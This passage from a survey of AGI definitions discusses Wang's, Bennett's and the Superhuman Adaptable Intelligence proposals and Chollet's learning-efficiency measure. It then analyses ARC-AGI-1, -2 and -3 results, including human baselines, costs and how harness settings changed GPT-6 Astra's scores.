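Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computer program can reliably determine which agents are AGI, and that an AI system therefore can't certify itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem applies to programs that might run forever, and Majumdar's agents have to finish within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle run each agent on all of them and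 check the scores. Even if the claim were true, it would rule out only a procedure that works for every agent. An examiner might still be able to determine whether a particular agent is AGI.

A more modest point in the paper remains valid despite these objections and does not need most of the mathematics. A claim that a system is AGI is incomplete until it specifies the tasks, the scoring and the resources. Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning without these details. A prediction that includes them avoids this criticism, though people could still disagree about whether success at those tasks should count as AGI.

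### Adaptation with limited resources

In 1995, Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". A doctor in an emergency ward works under these conditions, with an incomplete medical history and no time to consider every possible disease. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, falls outside Wang's definition because it would need unlimited computing power to consider every environment.

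Legg and Hutter rejected the condition of limited resources as either unnecessary or wrong. They argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they thought it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not seem more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

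The rat is a good argument against dividing performance by brain size, but Wang's definition doesn't require that. It concerns what a system does when it lacks the knowledge or time to work out the best answer. A lookup table, as in the old objection to the Turing test, never faces that problem. Legg and Hutter said they would not care if an agent with a very high score turned out to be such a table, since it would still solve a huge range of problems. By Wang's definition, it would not be intelligent at all. Choosing between the definitions means deciding whether intelligence is getting results or coping with limited knowledge and time, and no measurement can settle that. Wang's definition is closer to the conditions real machines work under, but it does not by itself provide a score.

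In _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett calls AGI "something of a Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which people see different things. He compares several definitions of intelligence, settles on adaptation, and defines AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to find out how unfamiliar things work, which is a demanding form of adaptation.

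Bennett divides the methods for making systems more intelligent into three groups. "Scale-maxing" means increasing resources such as computing power. "Simp-maxing" means seeking the simplest form, following Occam's razor. "W-maxing" means seeking the weakest constraints on what a system does, following a principle Bennett named after himself. A weaker constraint rules out fewer possibilities, so "the next number is even" is weaker than "the next number is 10". The weakness of a rule concerns what it allows, whereas the simplicity of a description depends on the language it is written in, as with the reference machine.

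One advantage of science as a criterion is that observations can prove a prediction wrong, whatever the judges think of the system that made it. The familiar disadvantage is that scientist is a human occupation, so someone would have to decide how much of a scientist's work a machine must do. A program that predicts how proteins fold is useful to science, for example, but it doesn't do all of that work, since it did not choose the question.

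### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) proposes giving up the term AGI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, is a co-author. The paper sorts existing definitions by whether a machine must already be able to do certain tasks or only be able to learn them, which is also how Gubrud's idea of AGI differed from Voss's. It also sorts them by whether they cover all tasks, important tasks, tasks that humans can do, or only the important tasks that humans can do.

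They say a useful definition must describe something that could exist, be consistent, and provide a way to measure progress. They argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because such definitions call humans general when humans are not. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no machine with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This criticism is misplaced, since the formula gives each agent a score, however low, and does not require success everywhere. Their other complaint, that nobody has turned the definition into a practical test, is fairer.

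Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't need to have every skill at once. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to do best. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that one problem. They argue that a machine that had to predict protein structures and also fold laundry would probably do neither as well as a specialist. They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, but the theorem averages over all possible problems and does not show that getting better at one particular problem makes a system worse at another. Their argument from limited resources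 is stronger, because effort spent on laundry is not available for proteins. But tasks often share a structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several such tasks together can improve performance.

### The dispute over human generality

The case for SAI depends heavily on the claim that human intelligence is specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution equipped people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easy to people but is much harder for computers than chess, which was never necessary for survival. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because the best programs play better. Some animals can also do things that people can't do well, such as navigating by echoes.

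LeCun had made the claim before the paper appeared, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, which no human can do. Hassabis argued that brains are still "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

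Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing the two, because they believe humans have neither. They doubt that a brain could learn anything computable, even under ideal conditions. Even if it could, they say, it would matter little, because real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see the problems they are unable to handle.

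Each side has a weak argument. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent for that alone. Running a program someone else wrote is also different from learning to solve the problem. On the other side, the fraction of all possible problems that people can handle is a poor measure of how specialised they are, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn, and any finite machine would also handle only a tiny fraction of them.

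The chess example is better evidence, because chess has patterns that programs exploit and people miss. It shows that humans have limits on problems other systems can solve, but not that humans are narrower than those systems, since Carlsen could also learn plumbing and a chess program could not. Both sides could accept that people can learn an unusually wide range of things and still do badly at many others. They would still disagree about how wide the range has to be to be called "general", and further experiments on people would not resolve that.

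### Who decides what is important

The abstract of the SAI paper describes the goal as a system that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". Goldfeder and colleagues object to using humans as the benchmark for progress, but their own definition still depends on human performance, and someone would have to choose the human baseline. They are consistent about the word "general", though, which they do not apply to SAI.

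Human interests also determine which tasks count. The formal definition covers any task that humans can do, but it covers tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues added this restriction to exclude endless useless tasks. They do not define utility, but they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible ways to do so. They consider the choice of definition largely separate from their argument.

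People who agree about everything a system can do could still disagree about whether it has SAI, because they define utility differently. Suppose a system quickly learns to predict share prices better than any person but can't learn to detect the early signs of a rare disease in poor countries, which people can't do either. The system might qualify if utility means economic value, because few patients could pay for the diagnosis, but it might not if utility means what a society agrees is important. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid such decisions by basing the weights on program length, but program length depends on the reference machine, which someone has to choose.

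Speed is also a complicated measure. A program might master a game in an hour by playing millions of games against itself, while a person takes months but plays only a few hundred, learning more from each one. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, whose measure does take experience into account, along with what the system knew beforehand. They disagree with Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence.

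## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: measuring how efficiently a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and become equally good at a game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. In 2026 the best AI systems passed 90% on both, but the people who run the benchmarks did not conclude that AGI had arrived.

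### Skill that developers can buy

A high score on a known task may reflect the developers' ability more than the machine's. An engineer can look at a question from an IQ test, work out the answer and write a program that gives it. Chollet writes that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper someone uses to write down a proof.

Developers can also increase a system's skill with more training data. For example, a program could keep a table with a good move for every video game situation it has seen and, in a new situation, copy the move from the most similar one. With enough data, it could play any video game well. More data would fill gaps in the table, but the program would be no better at handling situations unlike any in the table.

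Chollet explains the AI effect the same way. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, but a chess program may not have learned anything. He concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if that task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

His formula gives a system credit for each task in roughly this way:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

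Priors are the share of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information the system receives during training that it did not already have. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing given the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero. The full formula averages over many tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones.

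Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first system a score of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) and the second a score of 0.6 (0.6 / 1.0). By this measure, the first system is two and a half times as intelligent as the second on this task.

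These quantities are based on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. That choice usually matters less here because Chollet divides one length by another, while Legg and Hutter put the length in an exponent. An extra 100 bits makes little difference to a solution 10,000 bits long but a large difference to one of 200 bits.

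Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks the choice should be openly centred on humans. He compares intelligence with human physical fitness, which is general only within the range of things that human bodies do. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive on Venus. In his view, human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He presented his definition as a useful one, not as the one true definition.

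### How an ARC puzzle works

A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually between two and five. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has to construct the matching output, including working out its size. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can learn it in advance.

Chollet wanted people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so the puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Solving them requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of assumptions about the world that people seem to be born with. One is that neighbouring cells or cells of one colour can form an object, which persists when something covers part of it and can affect another object by touching it. Another is that some things act towards goals. Solvers also need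 to count, compare and sort quantities up to about ten, and to recognise basic geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet admitted that psychologists had not settled exactly what people know at birth and that ARC might not capture it correctly.

In one of his puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version on an eight-by-eight grid. In the first example's input, row 3 has a red cell in column 2 and a blue cell in column 7. In the output, the red cell has moved to column 6. Several rules fit this example, such as "move red four cells to the right" and "slide red until it touches blue".

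In the second example, red is in row 8 of column 4 and blue is in row 2 of the same column. In the output, red has moved up five cells to row 3, so red doesn't always move the same distance or in the same direction. In the test grid, red is in row 5, column 8, and blue is in row 5, column 3. The solver should therefore draw an 8 by 8 grid with blue in the same place and red in row 5, column 4. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but solvers get two attempts under the current rules (three in 2019).

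A system's score is essentially the share of puzzles it solves. It doesn't account for priors and experience, which are central to the definition. The test was designed to control for them by giving every solver the same few examples of an unfamiliar rule. The score therefore measures learning efficiency only if solvers start with little more than core knowledge.

### ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to o3

Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Language models did far worse. According to Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Developers had meanwhile made such models more than 10,000 times larger (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). By early 2024, the best score from any method was about 34%.

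The methods that did better were built for the puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, reached 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team that year. Nearly half the test may therefore have been open to brute-force search, which relies more on computing power than on reasoning. In 2024 the prize-winning team reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model on the examples in each new puzzle.

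In December 2024, OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet and colleagues later estimated the cost at $200 per puzzle for the first result and $20,000 for the second. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles. The version it later released scored lower, at 53% on its medium setting.

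All three o3 scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark. The foundation tested o3 on "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to a company's servers when testing that company's model.

Since March 2025, ARC Prize has reported the cost per puzzle alongside each score, which makes wasteful methods visible. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But cost per puzzle is a poor substitute for the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it covers the computing a system uses to answer and leaves out its training. A model trained on millions of puzzles can therefore look very efficient.

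### ARC-AGI-2 and its human baseline

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed every evaluation puzzle that a team had solved in the 2020 contest. The new puzzles have larger grids and more objects, and they often combine several rules or require finishing one step before starting the next. Some include a key. In one, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes show which colour to give the other shapes, so if the rectangle with two holes is red, every shape with two holes must become red. When it announced the benchmark in March, ARC Prize (2025) reported that AI systems had tried symmetry and mirroring on this puzzle but had not treated the rectangles as symbols.

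To get a human baseline, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people from many occupations in person, most of them in San Diego. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. A puzzle qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. ARC Prize's announcement gives the average participant's score as 60%, but also lists a "human panel" at 100%.

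The 100% listed for people on ARC-AGI-2 follows from the rule for choosing puzzles and is not any person's score, as a critic explains in the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*. The 98% listed for people on ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, is one person's score on the whole private set. The critic estimated from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that the average participant solved 53% or less of the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The paper reports that people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at individual test grids, and in 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle.

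The selection rule can also let in puzzles that few people can solve. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2 Technical Report*. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, there is about a 26% chance that two or more will succeed. On the other hand, the payment scheme may have made people seem less capable than they are. Participants had limited time and earned money for each solution, so they had an incentive to abandon a hard puzzle for an easier one.

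In May 2025 the best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues treated as noise. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro running in a harness from the company Poetiq that made the model check and revise its answers. Without the harness, Gemini scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The harness raised the cost to about $31 per puzzle. According to Poetiq's own figures, Opus 4.5 improved by a similar amount.

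The LessWrong critic reports 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at $1.90 per puzzle, and then 85% for Gemini Deep Think, which the critic had not thought possible. Scores above 90% followed in 2026. If human level is 53%, machines reached it with GPT-5.2 or Poetiq's harness, but if it is the panel's 100%, they still hadn't reached it at 90%.

ARC Prize offered a grand prize for a score of 85%, but nobody won it in 2025, because the contest has stricter rules than the public leaderboard. Teams must publish their code and run their systems without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes. The first-place team, NVARC, scored 24% on the private puzzles for $0.20 per puzzle.

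### Practice on similar puzzles

Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on a huge number of similar puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was happening with both benchmarks, though they could not tell whether it was deliberate. They call the result knowledge overfitting.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the next version of the benchmark, describes how a developer can train a model on puzzles like the benchmark's. The model invents puzzles and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any new one will resemble something the model has trained on, so it will have little to work out.

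ARC-AGI-2's public and hidden evaluation puzzles were closely matched to make scores on them comparable, but this also made practice on the public puzzles good preparation for the hidden ones. In 2019, Chollet warned that a benchmark should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. He expected handmade puzzles to meet that condition, and at the time no language model could generate them by the million.

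ARC's data files represent colours as digits. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention the benchmark or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. Its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising because ARC Prize publishes training puzzles for developers to use. This doesn't show how many points the model gained from practice, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure that. They also think that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to new problems, so the high scores are not just memory.

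Another way to check a score is to test whether a model can use the rule it has supposedly found in other tasks. *PotARCin* (2026) did this with public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Three leading models, at low reasoning settings, produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time. But they passed all five further tests (stating, classifying, generating, editing and inverting the rule) on only 38% to 58% of the puzzles.

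Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a system with an independent 80% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 33% of the time. A comparison with one test is more informative. Claude 4.6 Opus gave the right grid for 88% of puzzles and a correct statement of the rule for 67%, so on at least a fifth of the puzzles it got the grid right but did not state the rule correctly. People also sometimes solve problems they can't explain, but a right answer on these puzzles is still weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

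### A model that can do nothing else

In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant described a much smaller model in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*. It has 75 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas leading language models have billions or more. Its vocabulary consists of the ten colours and four markers for the layout of the grids, so it can't produce words. Cognizant trained it from scratch on ARC data, including recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of the examples. The training data included the example pairs from the public evaluation puzzles, but not the answers used for scoring.

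The model solved about 76% of those puzzles, and training and testing together took little more than four hours on one graphics processor. The 76% is the company's own figure, from a public set that has generally proved easier than the private one, so it isn't directly comparable with o3's 75.7%. An independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, cited in the LessWrong post, found an average human score of 64% on the same public set.

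If a program that can only fill in coloured grids scores higher than the average person in that study, the score alone can't show that a system is generally intelligent, just as success at chess or on the bar exam can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this as a risk for the whole approach, since a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure little more than aptitude for that class.

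In 2019, Chollet suggested that a machine that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called the idea highly speculative and said it might fail, as an earlier hope about chess had, especially if the puzzles could be solved by unintelligent shortcuts. Cognizant's model is a counterexample to his suggestion if the average score of those recruits counts as human level.

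Chollet's definition gives him a good reply. Cognizant's engineers gave their model its skill in just the way he described. They built the layout of a grid into it, added checks suited to the puzzles and gave it plenty of practice. His formula divides by priors and experience, so the model could solve many puzzles and still have a low intelligence score. But to make this reply, he has to give up the idea that the percentage alone measures intelligence. Interpreting the percentage requires knowing how the system was prepared, and ARC Prize does not know that for commercial models.

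CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, is the opposite case. It starts each puzzle with random settings and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, so its experience is about as limited as it could be. It has only 76,000 parameters, and it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Yet its designers built it for coloured grids, and it is no more general than Cognizant's model. A system can learn efficiently within a very narrow range, and testing it on one kind of puzzle can't show how wide that range is.

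The best argument for ARC is that it detected a change in systems that could already do many kinds of task. GPT-4o was one such system, yet it failed nearly all the puzzles. ARC scores then improved rapidly over a year, at the same time as new reasoning models brought large gains in mathematics and programming. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show precisely when this change began. ARC Prize is judging its own test, but o3's score did jump after years in which larger models had made little progress. Researchers could see from GPT-4o's results a limitation that its other abilities had hidden, though they can't infer from a high score what else a system can do.

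So far, ARC-AGI-2 also separates the two kinds of system better. Cognizant's model solved only about 17% of its puzzles, and a group of eight such models solved about 22%, again by the company's own count. The harder puzzles may need broader abilities, or small models may not have been trained on them enough yet.

Chollet said in December 2024, three months before the release of ARC-AGI-2, that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This rule doesn't depend on any single set of puzzles, and ARC Prize followed it when it replaced the static puzzles with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. But under this rule, whether a system counts as AGI depends on who searches for such tasks and how hard they search. If designers stop finding them, machines may have caught up, or the designers may have run out of ideas. And a machine that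 did every job better than people could still fail to qualify because it struggled with one odd puzzle that most people find easy.

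## ARC-AGI-3: how a score came to depend on the test set-up

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of the earlier versions with simple video games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize released it on 25 March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same 55 hidden games. The two tests differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could still use after each move, so whether a machine has reached human level on this benchmark depends on which test one accepts.

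### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough for the player to learn the controls. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the launch prompt told AI models only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to submit a move.

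ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes some of the games. In one, the player carries a symbol across a map to a matching object, and the symbol must be transformed several times on the way. In another, the player changes the volumes of several objects until their levels reach certain heights. A new player has to discover that clicking changes the volumes and that the heights matter.

ARC Prize's designers made 135 games. They published 25, keep 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserve 55 for the foundation's own contest. The games rely only on core knowledge, so they contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games differed, the designers tested whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

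They also tried to make the games hard to win by chance, because some games in a 2025 preview contest had been too easy for random search. The winning program was a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions.

### Scoring a level

The benchmark measures how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each completed level:

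level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. A model that finished in 10 would score 400%, but ARC Prize caps the score at 115% so that a lucky shortcut on one level can't dominate the result. ARC Prize also stops a model after 100 actions, five times the baseline, so the slowest possible success scores 4%.

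Later levels count for more, so the weights in a game with five levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. The final score is the average over all games.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can produce thousands of words of reasoning between two moves without lowering its score. This rule fits Chollet's 2019 definition, since each action gives the player more experience of the game. As in the earlier versions, though, the score doesn't account for any practice before the test, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI trained Astra on.

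### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco on games they had never seen, in 90-minute sessions. Participants received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

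ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%." As with ARC-AGI-2, that figure reflects only the rule for choosing games. In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

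The baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. For the last level of the game that 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline would be the higher of those two players' counts. The "median human" is therefore a typical successful player, even on levels that few people complete.

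At launch the baseline was stricter because it used the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026, after finding a level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best players. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. It put the combined effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point. For a model that finishes nearly every level, the switch to the median also affects how many levels count as better than human.

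### From under 1% to 99.9%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, at 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached 1.5% around the beginning of June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced a reworded prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

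OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. On 29 July OpenAI blamed the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it produces before its visible reply. The model could still see a record of its moves and short notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so about 40 frames would reach that limit even at one character per cell.

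OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison does not show which model is better, because Opus 5 was tested on a different set of games, the semi-private set. ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

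When Astra appeared, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model writes in its visible reply. One of Astra's notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, the player's position, the fact that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation becomes long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies:

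| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (approx.) | Provider Adapter cost (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

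The two headline scores come from different rows. With both harnesses at the same effort setting, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Each score comes from a single run because ARC Prize does not average over several. Every run cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper because the model did not have to work out the game again after every move. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and the 62.7% run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

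On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because with private reasoning off, the model works in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But lost reasoning can't easily explain the whole gap between the harnesses. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation, may have mattered more. ARC Prize has not published separate results for preserved reasoning and compaction.

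In the max-effort Provider Adapter run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought an AI would need more exploration even in games it could finish. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

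Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra a score of 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal. Most of the change may simply reflect a different effort setting, since ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for Astra at max effort and 99.9% at high effort.

### Which score describes the model

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states one side of the dispute in its title, and ARC Prize offers some support for this view. The Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, treats every company's model alike, and leaves the model to decide what goes into its notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions.

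A harness can supply intelligence that the model lacks. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested these on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% was partly due to its designers.

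The Provider Adapter is different because nothing in it is specific to these games. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepted general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to all of a company's API customers. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but thought doing so was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

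Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. This makes such scores a poor basis for ranking companies, but it casts little doubt on what Astra did, because rivals can build their own memory systems. Entrants in ARC Prize's open-source contest already do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that the leading entry in June kept only its instructions and recent history, while the runner-up updated a written memory about every ten steps.

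The human testers in San Francisco also remembered their plans between moves. The Standard harness makes a model work like a person who loses their train of thought after every move and has to continue from notes. The testers had no notepad, though, so they could not keep records as exact as Astra's. The Provider Adapter comes closer to the human conditions because it lets a plan continue from one move to the next, but neither harness reproduces them.

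A fairer human baseline for the Standard harness would use teams of people working in relay. Each person would make one move, write a note and leave, and the next would continue with only the notes and the record of earlier moves. If such teams scored about 60%, Astra's 62.7% would be a human-level result. The current baseline comes from people who worked without the severe restriction placed on the model.

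The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models, and it reflects a real weakness in Astra, which did not write down everything it would need later.

The harness also doesn't account for all of the 99.9% score. A forum commenter, intenex, quoted OpenAI as estimating that the older Sol would score about 30% with the same kind of harness. If that estimate is right, the two models' scores differ by about 70 points under similar conditions.

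The boundary between a system and its tools is still partly a convention. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program. But an employer who wanted to know whether Astra could do a job would presumably let it use a computer.

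### What a high score can show

Semafor reported at launch that, according to its makers, the new test would "warn when true artificial general intelligence arrives". Chollet had been more cautious in 2024, writing that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", as quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model meaningful progress but did not claim it was AGI. The test's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people face.

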